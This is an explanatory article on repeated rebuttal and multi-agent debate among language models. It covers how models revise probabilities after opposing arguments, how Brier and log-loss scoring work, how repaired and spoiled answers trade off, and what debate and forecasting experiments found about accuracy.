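# Repeated rebuttal and the accuracy of model predictions

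## How a model revises a probability after an opposing argument

Repeated rebuttal is a procedure in which a language model predicts an event by stating a probability and its reasons, then reads an argument against those reasons, usually from a second model, and states a probability again. The exchange can end there or run for many rounds. Developers of forecasting systems try it because the opponent may raise a fact the first model overlooked or find a mistake in its reasoning, which should make the revised probability more accurate. The revised probability can also be less accurate, since the model may change its probability in response to an argument that contains nothing new.

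A model's single-shot prediction is the probability it gives before it sees any opposing argument. A rebuttal is an argument that answers the other side's stated prediction or reasoning, and a round is one cycle in which each model reads the other side's latest argument and restates its prediction. The obvious alternative to rebuttal is an independent aggregate, which is the median, mean or majority vote of several predictions that the models make without any exchange. An independent aggregate takes less compute, so rebuttal is worth using only if it produces more accurate predictions.

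### Origins

Before language models existed, researchers were already asking people to revise estimates in rounds. In the 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. This procedure became the Delphi method. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) described three features: anonymous answers, a controlled summary of each round before the next, and a statistic such as the median as the group's answer. Dalkey's panels improved more often than not, though Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called the conventional technique unreliable.

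Two papers from May 2023 introduced multi-agent debate, in which copies of a language model respond to one another's answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and answered again. Their accuracy on arithmetic problems was 82%, against 67% for a single copy. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), one copy attacked another's answer before a judge, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on 200 trick arithmetic questions rose from 26% to 37%. However, later controlled comparisons found that unstructured debate had limited gains over a majority vote, according to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026).

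### The procedure, step by step

The 2023 papers scored answers as right or wrong. Scoring probabilities takes a little more care, starting with the choice of a question whose outcome can be checked. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether new US unemployment claims in a certain week of June 2025 would exceed 220,000. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) ran Delphi panels of language models on quantities such as the chance that an attacker with given skills succeeds against a defended target. No single event can show what that chance was, so nobody can directly score a revision of it.

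Schneider and Schramm next prompt the model for a single-shot prediction. Before writing a number between 0 and 100, the model must note how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, how the event might and might not come about, and why its forecast is not higher or lower. The number is ordinary output text and is not guaranteed to match any quantity inside the model. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), whose models write out a probability for every possible answer in every round, describes such figures as noisy proxies that depend on the wording of the prompt. The second prompt never has the same wording as the first, so some of the change between the two numbers may come from the wording alone. Asking the model again without showing it any argument would separate the effect of the wording from that of the argument, but Schneider and Schramm did not run this control.

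In Schneider and Schramm's design, the model then receives the other forecasters' reasoning and percentages. The prompt instructs it to identify any points it had not considered and say whether it finds them convincing, without feeling obliged to change its forecast. These texts are not strictly rebuttals, because the other forecasters wrote them before seeing the model's forecast. *EVINCE* (Chang, 2024; revised September 2026), a framework for dialogues between two models, comes closer to strict rebuttal. The first model gives a prediction with arguments, and the second refutes both and offers its own prediction. The two models then continue taking turns.

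Finally, the model restates its prediction. A prompt in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, requires the model to state whether it is keeping or changing its answer and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. Small differences in a prompt's wording affect this step. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made GPT-3.5 less likely to change its answer led to longer debates and better final answers.

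After that, the exchange repeats or stops. If it repeats, experimenters choose how much of the earlier conversation to show the models. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each model keeps its own dialogue history and also sees the others' responses from the previous round. Most designs fix the number of rounds in advance. Schneider and Schramm allowed one revision, and *Relational Priors* allowed two. Liang and colleagues set a limit of three rounds but let the judge end the debate early.

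### Who does the opposing

In the simplest arrangement, two different models each defend their own prediction. Du and colleagues tried this in 2023 with ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 school mathematics problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17. Twenty problems are too few to be strong evidence, but one transcript shows how an exchange can help. Both models began with wrong answers, and ChatGPT reached the right one by using a correct step from Bard's faulty solution. The arrangement produces no rebuttal when both models make the same prediction.

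In their experiments, Liang and colleagues instructed the model on the negative side to disagree and to give reasons and an answer. When a model objects without being told to, the fact that it objects is some evidence that the prediction looks wrong from another standpoint. But a model instructed to object would do so whatever the prediction was, so only the content of its objection should count as evidence. A revising model that does not know its opponent was instructed to disagree may give the objection too much weight.

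Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the opponent was told to disagree. Some disagreement improved results on their translation task, but an instruction to disagree on every point did not give the best results. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the judge picked the negative side's answer 124 times in 200 and the affirmative side's 67 times, with 9 ties. They took this to mean that the second speaker was correcting the first one's mistakes, but a judge biased toward objections would produce the same count. Chang's framework makes the level of disagreement an adjustable setting called "contentiousness", which starts at 90% and falls as the two predictions converge.

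When three or more models exchange forecasts, each one receives information about which way the group leans as well as the arguments. For example, a model that predicted 40% might receive two forecasts of 80%, along with the reasons for them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) represents the two kinds of information separately, with one term for the count of peers' answers and another for the model's private critique of what they wrote. Lorenz and Fritz follow the Delphi tradition by using another language model as a mediator between the panelists. The mediator passes on summary statistics and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to anyone.

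A model can also argue with a copy of itself. Copies often start with different answers because models choose their words partly at random. Du and colleagues, for example, saw GPT-3.5 give a range of first answers to one question. But copies share their training, and presumably many of their errors. To measure the effect of this shared training, Schneider and Schramm compared groups of three identical models with mixed groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chang suggests instructing two copies to take opposite stances.

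### Scoring a probability

Whoever makes the opposing arguments, the model produces a series of probabilities, and each can be scored for accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.50 always scores 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*.

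Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log loss from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of exactly 1 would have an infinite log loss, and this forecast is possible when the prompt accepts any number from 0 to 100.

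Both scores are strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, and only by doing so. A line of algebra shows it for the Brier score. If the event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

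The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than q, and it is zero only when p equals q.

A set of forecasts is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is not enough by itself, since someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore also consider sharpness, which is how far the forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. Rebuttal can easily make forecasts sharper but less well calibrated. If a model says 0.70 on each of 100 questions and 70 of the events happen, its average Brier score is 0.21. If an exchange of arguments then pushes every forecast to 0.90 without adding any information, the score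 improves on 70 questions, but the average worsens to 0.25 because the penalty on each of the other 30 rises from 0.49 to 0.81. Counting the questions on which the revision helped would therefore wrongly suggest that it made the forecasts more accurate overall.

A single question shows a different difficulty. Suppose an event happens, and a model's forecast over the exchange ran 0.60, 0.75, 0.70.

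| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| After round 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |
| After round 2 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The final forecast, 0.7, was more accurate than the first, 0.6, but less accurate than the second, 0.75. The exchange improved the prediction but went on one round too long. Reporting only the first and last scores would show the improvement but not when it stopped. An observer also couldn't have known from the three forecasts alone to stop at 0.75. If the event had not happened, the Brier scores would have been 0.36, 0.5625 and 0.49, and the first forecast would have been the most accurate.

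If two other models had predicted 0.72 and 0.80 without reading any arguments, the independent aggregate (the median of the three single-shot predictions) would be 0.72. Its Brier score would be 0.078, which is better than the 0.090 for the exchange's final prediction of 0.70.

### Agreement, convergence, overshoot and drift

The outcome is unknown while the models are still arguing, so anyone deciding when to stop can only watch how the predictions move. Agreement means the predictions lie within a set distance of each other. For single answers, the equivalent is unanimity, which *When Order Matters* (2026) measures as the share of questions on which all three models give the same answer. Convergence means the predictions have stopped changing by more than a set amount. Either can occur without the other, as the invented trajectories below show. In these examples, a gap of at most 0.05 counts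 as agreement, and a last change of at most 0.02 counts as convergence.

| Model A | Model B | Agreement | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.55, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.80, 0.68, 0.64, 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30, 0.36, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.80, 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 | No | Yes |
| 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 | 0.53, 0.61, 0.69, 0.77 | Yes | No |
| 0.30, 0.70, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.70, 0.30 | No | No |

In the last row, each model keeps switching to the position the other has just left. None of the rows shows whether the predictions are accurate. Chang gives the limiting case, in which two models hold the same wrong distribution, so the distance between them is zero but their error is the same as when they started.

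Overshoot and drift are defined relative to what the evidence supports, so measuring them requires a standard from outside the exchange. Bayes' rule provides this standard by multiplying the old odds by how much more likely the new information is if the event is going to happen than if it is not. If a model is at 0.60, or odds of 3 to 2, and an argument contains a fact that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen, the new odds are 3 to 1, and the justified posterior is 0.75. A model that moves from 0.60 to 0.90 after this argument has overshot, because it moved in the right direction but too far.

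A model that overshoots can still score better on a single question, because 0.90 scores better than 0.75 if the event happens. Over many such questions, the event happens three times in four, and by the formula above the overshoot worsens the average score by (0.90 − 0.75)², or 0.0225. In practice, the hard part is knowing how much weight a paragraph of argument deserves, which is seldom as clear as "twice as likely".

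Drift is systematic movement over rounds that new information does not explain. Suppose the model moves correctly to 0.75 and its opponent then repeats the same fact in other words. The justified posterior is still 0.75, so if the forecasts run 0.75, 0.79, 0.83, 0.86, the later steps are drift, even though each is small enough to look cautious. The two models in the table that climb together from about 0.50 to about 0.75 would also be drifting if neither had added anything new after its first argument. One climbing series is weak evidence of drift, because stated probabilities vary from one request to the next. A forecast that goes 0.75, 0.77, 0.74, 0.75 is just noisy. To tell drift from noise, an experimenter has to average the movement over many questions and check whether it still goes in one direction.

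## Errors repaired and correct answers spoiled, round by round

An opposing argument can correct only wrong answers and spoil only right ones, so the effect of revision on accuracy depends partly on how often the model was right before the exchange began. Chang expressed this as an identity in the September 2026 version of *EVINCE*, which also withdrew an earlier theorem about the best way to pair two models.

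### Repairs against corruptions

Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects. The corruption rate, f, is the share of right first answers that it spoils. After revision, the right answers are the ones that were right and stayed right, p(1 − f), plus the ones that were wrong and got corrected, (1 − p)r. Subtracting the original p leaves

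change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pf.

The identity holds as long as the procedure always returns an answer. It follows from counting the answers, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can measure r and f.

The same rates of repair and spoiling can raise a weaker model's accuracy and lower a stronger one's. Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 repairs 12 of its 40 wrong answers and spoils 6 of its 60 right ones, so it finishes with 66. A model that starts with 90 repairs 3 of its 10 wrong answers and spoils 9 of its 90 right ones, so it finishes with 84.

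Revision breaks even when f/r = (1 − p)/p. At 60% accuracy, the corruption rate can be as high as two-thirds of the repair rate before revision does net harm. At 90% it can be only one-ninth, and at 95% one-nineteenth. This is why Chang argues that revision must become more selective as models improve. One way is to revise only the doubtful questions. Suppose the model with 90% accuracy is right half the time on the 10% of questions where two of its attempts disagree. With the same r and f, revising only those questions raises accuracy by 10 points on them and 1 point overall, whereas revising every question lowers overall accuracy by 6 points.

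This reasoning holds r and f fixed while p rises, but a stronger model may also be better at telling a sound objection from a bad one, which would raise r and lower f.

If the rates did stay the same from round to round, accuracy would approach r/(r + f) wherever it started, because at that level each round would repair as many answers as it spoiled. For the rates above, that level is 75%.

| First answers | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Eventually |
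|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 69.6% | 71.8% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 75% |

Real exchanges are unlikely to be this regular. The first round probably repairs the easiest errors, so the repair rate would be lower in the second.

The identity also treats every answer as right or wrong. Applying it to probabilities requires a cutoff such as 0.5, which hides how far a forecast moved. If an event happens, a forecast that falls from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a corruption and worsens the Brier score by 0.10, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't count as one, even though it worsens the score by 0.20. The experiments below all scored answers as right or wrong, so they mostly show whether revision leads a model to the correct answer, and provide much less evidence about calibration.

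### What to compare the final answer with

A transcript alone cannot show how much the opponent contributed, because the model might have changed its answer anyway. Estimating that contribution requires comparing the model's answer after the exchange with the one it would have given without it, and several baselines could stand in for the latter.

Comparing a debate with a single call to the model is the easiest comparison and the one that most favors debate. The debating model gets more attempts, more text to work from and a chance to revise its answer, and any of these could help without an opponent. Giving the other method the same number of calls removes the advantage in attempts. If two models give three answers each, the other method can aggregate six independent answers. Debate still takes more compute with equal calls, because the models also have to process one another's arguments.

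Self-correction, in which a model reviews only its own previous answer, controls for the effect of a second look. If debate does better than self-correction with the same prompt and the same number of calls, the other side's text is probably the reason. An experimenter can also replace that text with reasoning about an unrelated problem to test whether a longer prompt has an effect regardless of its content.

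*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) ran most of these comparisons side by side. Ten copies of one model answered a question, revised twice after reading the other nine copies' answers and reasoning, and then voted. In the self-correction condition, the copies did the same without seeing one another's work. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. The three models tested have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

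| Accuracy (%) | One call | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

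Debate appears to add 33 points over the single call in the first row, but self-correction added 35 without an opponent, so the single call can be a misleading baseline. Part of the gain may come from the prompts, because the first prompt limited working to four lines and the revision prompt did not repeat that limit.

Debate was less accurate than self-correction in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. Debate also used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On GSM-Hard, Qwen used about 18,200 tokens per problem in debate and 5,400 in self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a single copy with a larger token allowance and an instruction to check its work. On MMLU-Hard, a single copy of Qwen matched self-correction's 66.7% with only 619 tokens. On GSM-Hard it reached 43.5%, well below the result for debate.

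The results are stronger evidence that debate added nothing to self-correction than that self-correction is superior. Debate's 6-point deficit with Qwen on MMLU-Hard comes from three runs of 100 questions, on which debate scored 63%, 65% and 54%. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, self-correction fell to 60.0% and debate scored 61.7%.

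### Accuracy from one round to the next

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard, the worst in the table, came from the debate itself. A vote on the copies' first answers was right 27.7% of the time. This fell to 18.3% after the copies read one another's work, and was 20.7% after a second round. In the second round, copies that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Out of 300 attempts, only self-correction succeeded on 100 and only debate succeeded on 17. In 56 of the 100 where debate failed and self-correction succeeded, most of the copies had been right before the debate started.

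A correct answer can appear to be spoiled when the model's reply was cut off, even if the model didn't change its mind. In a first version of the MMLU-Hard test, Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each reply to 350 tokens, which cut off 82% of Ministral's final replies in debate before they stated an answer. Debate scored 26 points below self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3 points.

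Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard show why the repair and corruption rates need to be weighted by the shares of wrong and right answers. Individual copies repaired 18.9% of wrong answers in a round and spoiled 12.9% of right ones. About 60% of the copies' answers were right at the end. At that level, repairs add 7.6 points (0.4 × 18.9) and corruptions remove 7.7 (0.6 × 12.9), so another round would change almost nothing. Bertalanič and Fortuna nevertheless call this constructive, because the repair rate is higher, and blame the final vote for the team's poor result. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's rates were 18.8% and 6.9%, so repairs and corruptions would balance at 73% accuracy. Only 56% of the copies' answers were right at the end, and the team's accuracy was still rising, as expected.

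By the end of the MMLU-Hard debates, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies in a team gave the same answer, compared with 81.7% under self-correction, but the debating team was right only 60.7% of the time. Stated confidence was also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After debate, copies with right answers were only 1.4 points more confident than copies with wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points after self-correction.

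Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took a majority vote on each group's independent first answers as the baseline and compared it with a vote after two rounds of debate. The tasks were CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives accuracy before and after debate for five of the groups.

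| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across ten groups and three tasks, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the pattern by task is hard to attribute to chance. All ten groups got worse on CommonSenseQA, while six of ten got better on GSM8K. A mistake in arithmetic is easy to demonstrate. By contrast, one sample CommonSenseQA question asks what reputation a product has if it doesn't last, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". A model can make a decent case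 for any of these, so an argument can more easily spoil a right answer than repair a wrong one.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents that had kept a right answer through the first round were also less likely to keep it through the second, so the corruption rate was rising. The prompt may have contributed, since it presented the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer.

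The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models resist bad arguments better. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the GSM-Hard test with Qwen2.5-32B, which was twice as accurate on a single call as the 7B model. Debate trailed self-correction by 4.4 points, up from 2.2 with the smaller model. They also tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. On MMLU-Hard, debate was right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote on ten independent answers.

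The reasoning model became more accurate because it changed few correct answers to wrong ones. In the first round, 3.3% of its answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% went the other way. In the second round, the figures were 1.5% and 0.3%. If these are shares of all answers, the net gain is 3.9 points, almost exactly the team's improvement. So a model with high initial accuracy can benefit from debate if its corruption rate is low enough. However, the test had only 100 questions, and on GSM-Hard the same model's accuracy fell from 73% to 72%.

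*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on a wider range of models and tasks, with 500 questions from each dataset. Accuracy fluctuated or leveled off with extra rounds. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, it declined slightly after the first few rounds. Adding agents helped somewhat more. Going from two to six raised accuracy on the same task from 53.4% to 56.6%, though not steadily. Averaged over seven text datasets, debate in the style of Du and colleagues scored between 0.2 points below and 1.3 points above a vote on five independent answers, depending on the model.

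Li and colleagues also tested the method of Liang and colleagues, in which one side must oppose the other. Of the methods they tested, this is the closest to rebuttal. Average accuracy fell from 51.0% on a single call to 38.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 58.2% to 45.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and by only 1.7 points for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger models withstand adversarial debate better, which would mean a lower corruption rate. However, GPT-4o-mini had the highest single-call average of the five models, and its accuracy still fell by 6 points.

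### Debates that stop at agreement

All debates in *The Cost of Consensus* and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* ran for a set number of rounds. Other designs stop as soon as the models agree, so only disputed questions reach the later rounds. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, used such a design to decide whether a passage helps answer a search query. Two copies of Llama-3.3-70B started from opposite assigned positions and criticized each other's arguments until they agreed or reached a limit. A further call to a language model settled any remaining disputes.

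On 700 test cases, Ban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on relevant passages and the accuracy on irrelevant ones.

| Maximum rounds | Irrelevant passages | Relevant passages | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 95.7% | 93.2% |

The second round corrected the labels of many irrelevant passages that the models had marked relevant, with little loss on the relevant ones. In the third round, the gain on irrelevant passages and the loss on relevant ones were about equal. Ban and colleagues also found that more rounds did not consistently reduce the share of agreements that were wrong. Every round limit was tested on the same 700 cases, so the comparison is fair even though harder cases went on longer.

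In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) examined what happens when models start out divided. Three small models judged whether a student's solution to a problem was correct, then criticized one another's verdicts until they all agreed or had completed five rounds. All seven of the main debate line-ups scored below their strongest member working alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 points. For example, three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% together, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone.

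When all three models agreed at the start, the debate ended and their answer could not change. The losses came from questions on which they disagreed. In 35% to 40% of these, incorrect reasoning from the others swayed a model that had been right. Laddha and colleagues describe that model as facing two opposing arguments. If it was outnumbered two to one, a majority vote would already have been wrong, so its change of mind lost a chance to correct the group's answer but did not spoil a correct one.

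The line-up that scored 3.29 points below Qwen3-4B alone combined it with two weaker models, whose own accuracies were 85.96% and 76.89%. A vote among the three might also have scored below Qwen3-4B. Comparing the debate with a vote on the same three first verdicts would show how much of the loss came from arguing and how much from including weaker models.

### Why longer debates have worse records

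When debates stop at agreement, the longer ones contain more of the hard questions, because models tend to agree quickly on easy ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, debates that ended after one round were right about 82% of the time, and longer ones 46%. That gap alone doesn't show that the additional rounds made the answers worse.

Selection alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose the models are right on 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, however long they argue. If easy questions make up 84% of the one-round debates and 12% of the longer ones, the two accuracies are

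0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 40% = 82%

0.12 × 90% + 0.88 × 40% = 46%.

These shares are invented, but they reproduce both figures even if the extra rounds have no effect. The extra rounds could also help and still leave the same gap, if accuracy on the disputed questions would have been even lower without them.

A better test would record the models' answer at the point where a debate would normally stop, then make them continue and compare that answer with the final one. For questions on which the models agreed after one round, this would show how often further argument spoils a right answer and how often it uncovers a shared mistake. For disputed questions, the early answer would be a vote or an average taken after the first round. If these early answers were also right about 46% of the time, the later rounds made no difference to accuracy, but if they were right only 40% of the time, the later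 rounds helped despite their poor record.

Forcing another round changes the models' task. Two models that agree have no objection to raise, so the experimenter must either prompt them to look again or instruct one of them to disagree, and these instructions could produce different corruption rates. The test would also need a self-correction condition with the same number of extra calls. By the identity, since 82% of the early agreements were already right, another round would improve their accuracy only if its corruption rate were below about 22% of its repair rate.

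## Evidence from forecasts of real events

Forecasts of real events allow a finer test than exam questions do. Each forecast is a probability, so an experimenter can score any revision, even one that stays on the same side of 50%. A model also can't have memorized the answer if the event happened after its training ended. However, the outcomes are noisy, because events with a true 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Detecting a small gain in accuracy therefore takes hundreds of questions.

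### One revision on 202 questions

Schneider and Schramm tested whether three models forecast better after reading one another's reasoning. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others consisted of three copies of one of these models. Schneider and Schramm also varied how much background each model received. For each question, they had Gemini condense commentary from Metaculus into three pieces. For the question about unemployment claims, one piece gave recent weekly figures, another covered layoffs and hiring, and the third listed the states where claims had risen or fallen most. Every model received all three pieces when information was shared, but when it was distributed, each received a different piece and could learn the rest only from the other models.

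The group's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. Schneider and Schramm compared this median before and after the exchange, so their baseline is an aggregate of independent forecasts. The p-value in the table is the chance of a change at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if revision made no difference.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
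|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Same-model groups did not improve. Mixed groups with shared information improved by 0.020, or about 4%, which is roughly the gain from raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Their Brier score also improved, from 0.162 to 0.153. Mixed groups with distributed information improved slightly more on average, but the changes varied twice as much from question to question, so chance could more easily explain the result.

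The one significant result is weak evidence because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting the p-values. If revision had no effect in any condition, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower about 7% of the time. Neither the log loss result nor the Brier result (p = 0.014) meets the usual corrected threshold for four tests, which is p < 0.0125.

The other three results are weak evidence that revision has no effect. Schneider and Schramm calculated that a change had to be at least 0.023 in the first condition, and between 0.038 and 0.061 in the others, to have an 80% chance of being detected. All four observed changes were below these thresholds.

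The change was significant in mixed groups and not in same-model groups, but showing that mixing models matters requires comparing the two changes directly. With shared information, they differ by 0.040, about 2.5 standard errors if the two conditions are treated as independent. With distributed information, they differ by 0.030, or 1.1 standard errors. These results are some evidence that different models help one another more than copies do. The same-model groups also had a second look at each question and the same revision prompt, so these two factors alone probably do not explain the mixed groups' gain.

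Most of the harm in the same-model conditions came from Gemini. Log loss rose by 0.047 and 0.052 for Gemini groups, while the changes for GPT-5 and Claude groups ranged from −0.017 to +0.009. Each figure is based on only 67 or 68 questions. The harm may have come from how Gemini revises its forecasts rather than from grouping copies of the same model.

Schneider and Schramm had expected models to benefit by pooling their facts, but the background had little value. Before any exchange, individual forecasts made with all three pieces of background were not significantly better than forecasts made with none, so the experiment could not show whether an exchange spreads useful information. Mixed groups with distributed information scored 0.475 before reading one another's reasoning, slightly better than the 0.481 that mixed groups with shared information scored afterward. The difference may well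 be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the extra background made forecasts more accurate.

Because the models revised only once and read no true rebuttals, the results leave open what several rounds of rebuttal would do.

### Exchanging arguments without probabilities

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which the background did contain useful facts. It introduced a system called InfoDelphi and tested it on 250 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had resolved between September and December 2025. Each question came with up to 20 documents from before the outcome. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all read the most relevant half of the documents, and the system divided the other half among them. Each copy made a forecast, then sent the others its argument and the documents it had cited, but not its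 probability. The copies then forecast again, and the system averaged their answers.

| Procedure | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided documents, no exchange | 0.1698 |
| Divided documents, arguments exchanged once | 0.1647 |
| Same documents, arguments and probabilities exchanged once | 0.1815 |
| Same documents, only arguments exchanged once | 0.1649 |
| A forecast of 23.2% on every question | 0.1782 |

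When the documents were divided, the exchange improved the score by 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance. The standard debate (third row) did worse than giving every question the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes (last row), which a real forecaster would not know in advance. After one exchange in the standard debate, the copies' disagreement had shrunk by about three-quarters, and their errors were almost perfectly correlated.

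Li and colleagues conclude that dividing the evidence is the main source of InfoDelphi's advantage, but the fourth row complicates this. When all the copies read the same documents but did not see one another's probabilities, they scored 0.1649, practically the same as InfoDelphi. On these questions, hiding the probabilities seems to have been enough to match it. That was not the case on a second set of 231 questions, from a benchmark called FutureX, where the copies scored 0.2426 with shared documents and hidden probabilities, and 0.2212 with divided documents.

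The exchange worked well on one Polymarket question, which was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30. The market had opened after their August 15 summit in Alaska, but two copies treated reports of that summit as evidence for "yes" and forecast 97%. The third forecast 3% because the summit was already over and nobody had scheduled another. After the exchange, the forecasts were 7%, 8% and 4%. No second meeting took place, so a majority vote on the first forecasts would have been wrong.

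Another question was whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would move to a new team before the trade deadline. None of the documents mentioned a possible trade, so the copies forecast 18%, 18% and 27%. After the exchange they forecast 12%, 14% and 14%, although they had learned only that the others had found no news either. Phillips was traded, so the exchange had made the forecasts less accurate.

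A simple formula improved the forecasts more than exchanging arguments did. Li and colleagues moved every final forecast toward 30%, by half the distance if it was above 30% and by a fifth if it was below. This improved the standard debate's score from 0.1815 to 0.1650, over three times InfoDelphi's gain from the exchange. It improved InfoDelphi's score to 0.1575, and the difference between the two was no longer significant. Li and colleagues chose the formula's settings using these same questions, which overstates its benefit here, but the same settings also improved InfoDelphi's score on FutureX, from 0.2212 to 0.2006. Language models tend to give "yes" too high a probability on questions like these, and an exchange between copies does not remove a bias they all share.

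### More than one round

Li and colleagues also let the copies exchange arguments a second time. The score improved slightly, again by too little to rule out chance. This is the closest known test of repeated argument on resolved questions, but the copies were cooperating. No known study has run several rounds of argument between assigned opponents and scored their probabilities against real outcomes.

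Some evidence comes from numerical estimates with known answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of five copies of a model, which made rough estimates and revised them twice after seeing their teammates' answers. Averaged over 15 small models, the error was 2.281 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for a single copy, 2.251 for five independent estimates combined, and 2.233 after the two revisions. The total improvement was 2.1%, and it took fifteen answers instead of one. Revision helped eight of the models and hurt four.

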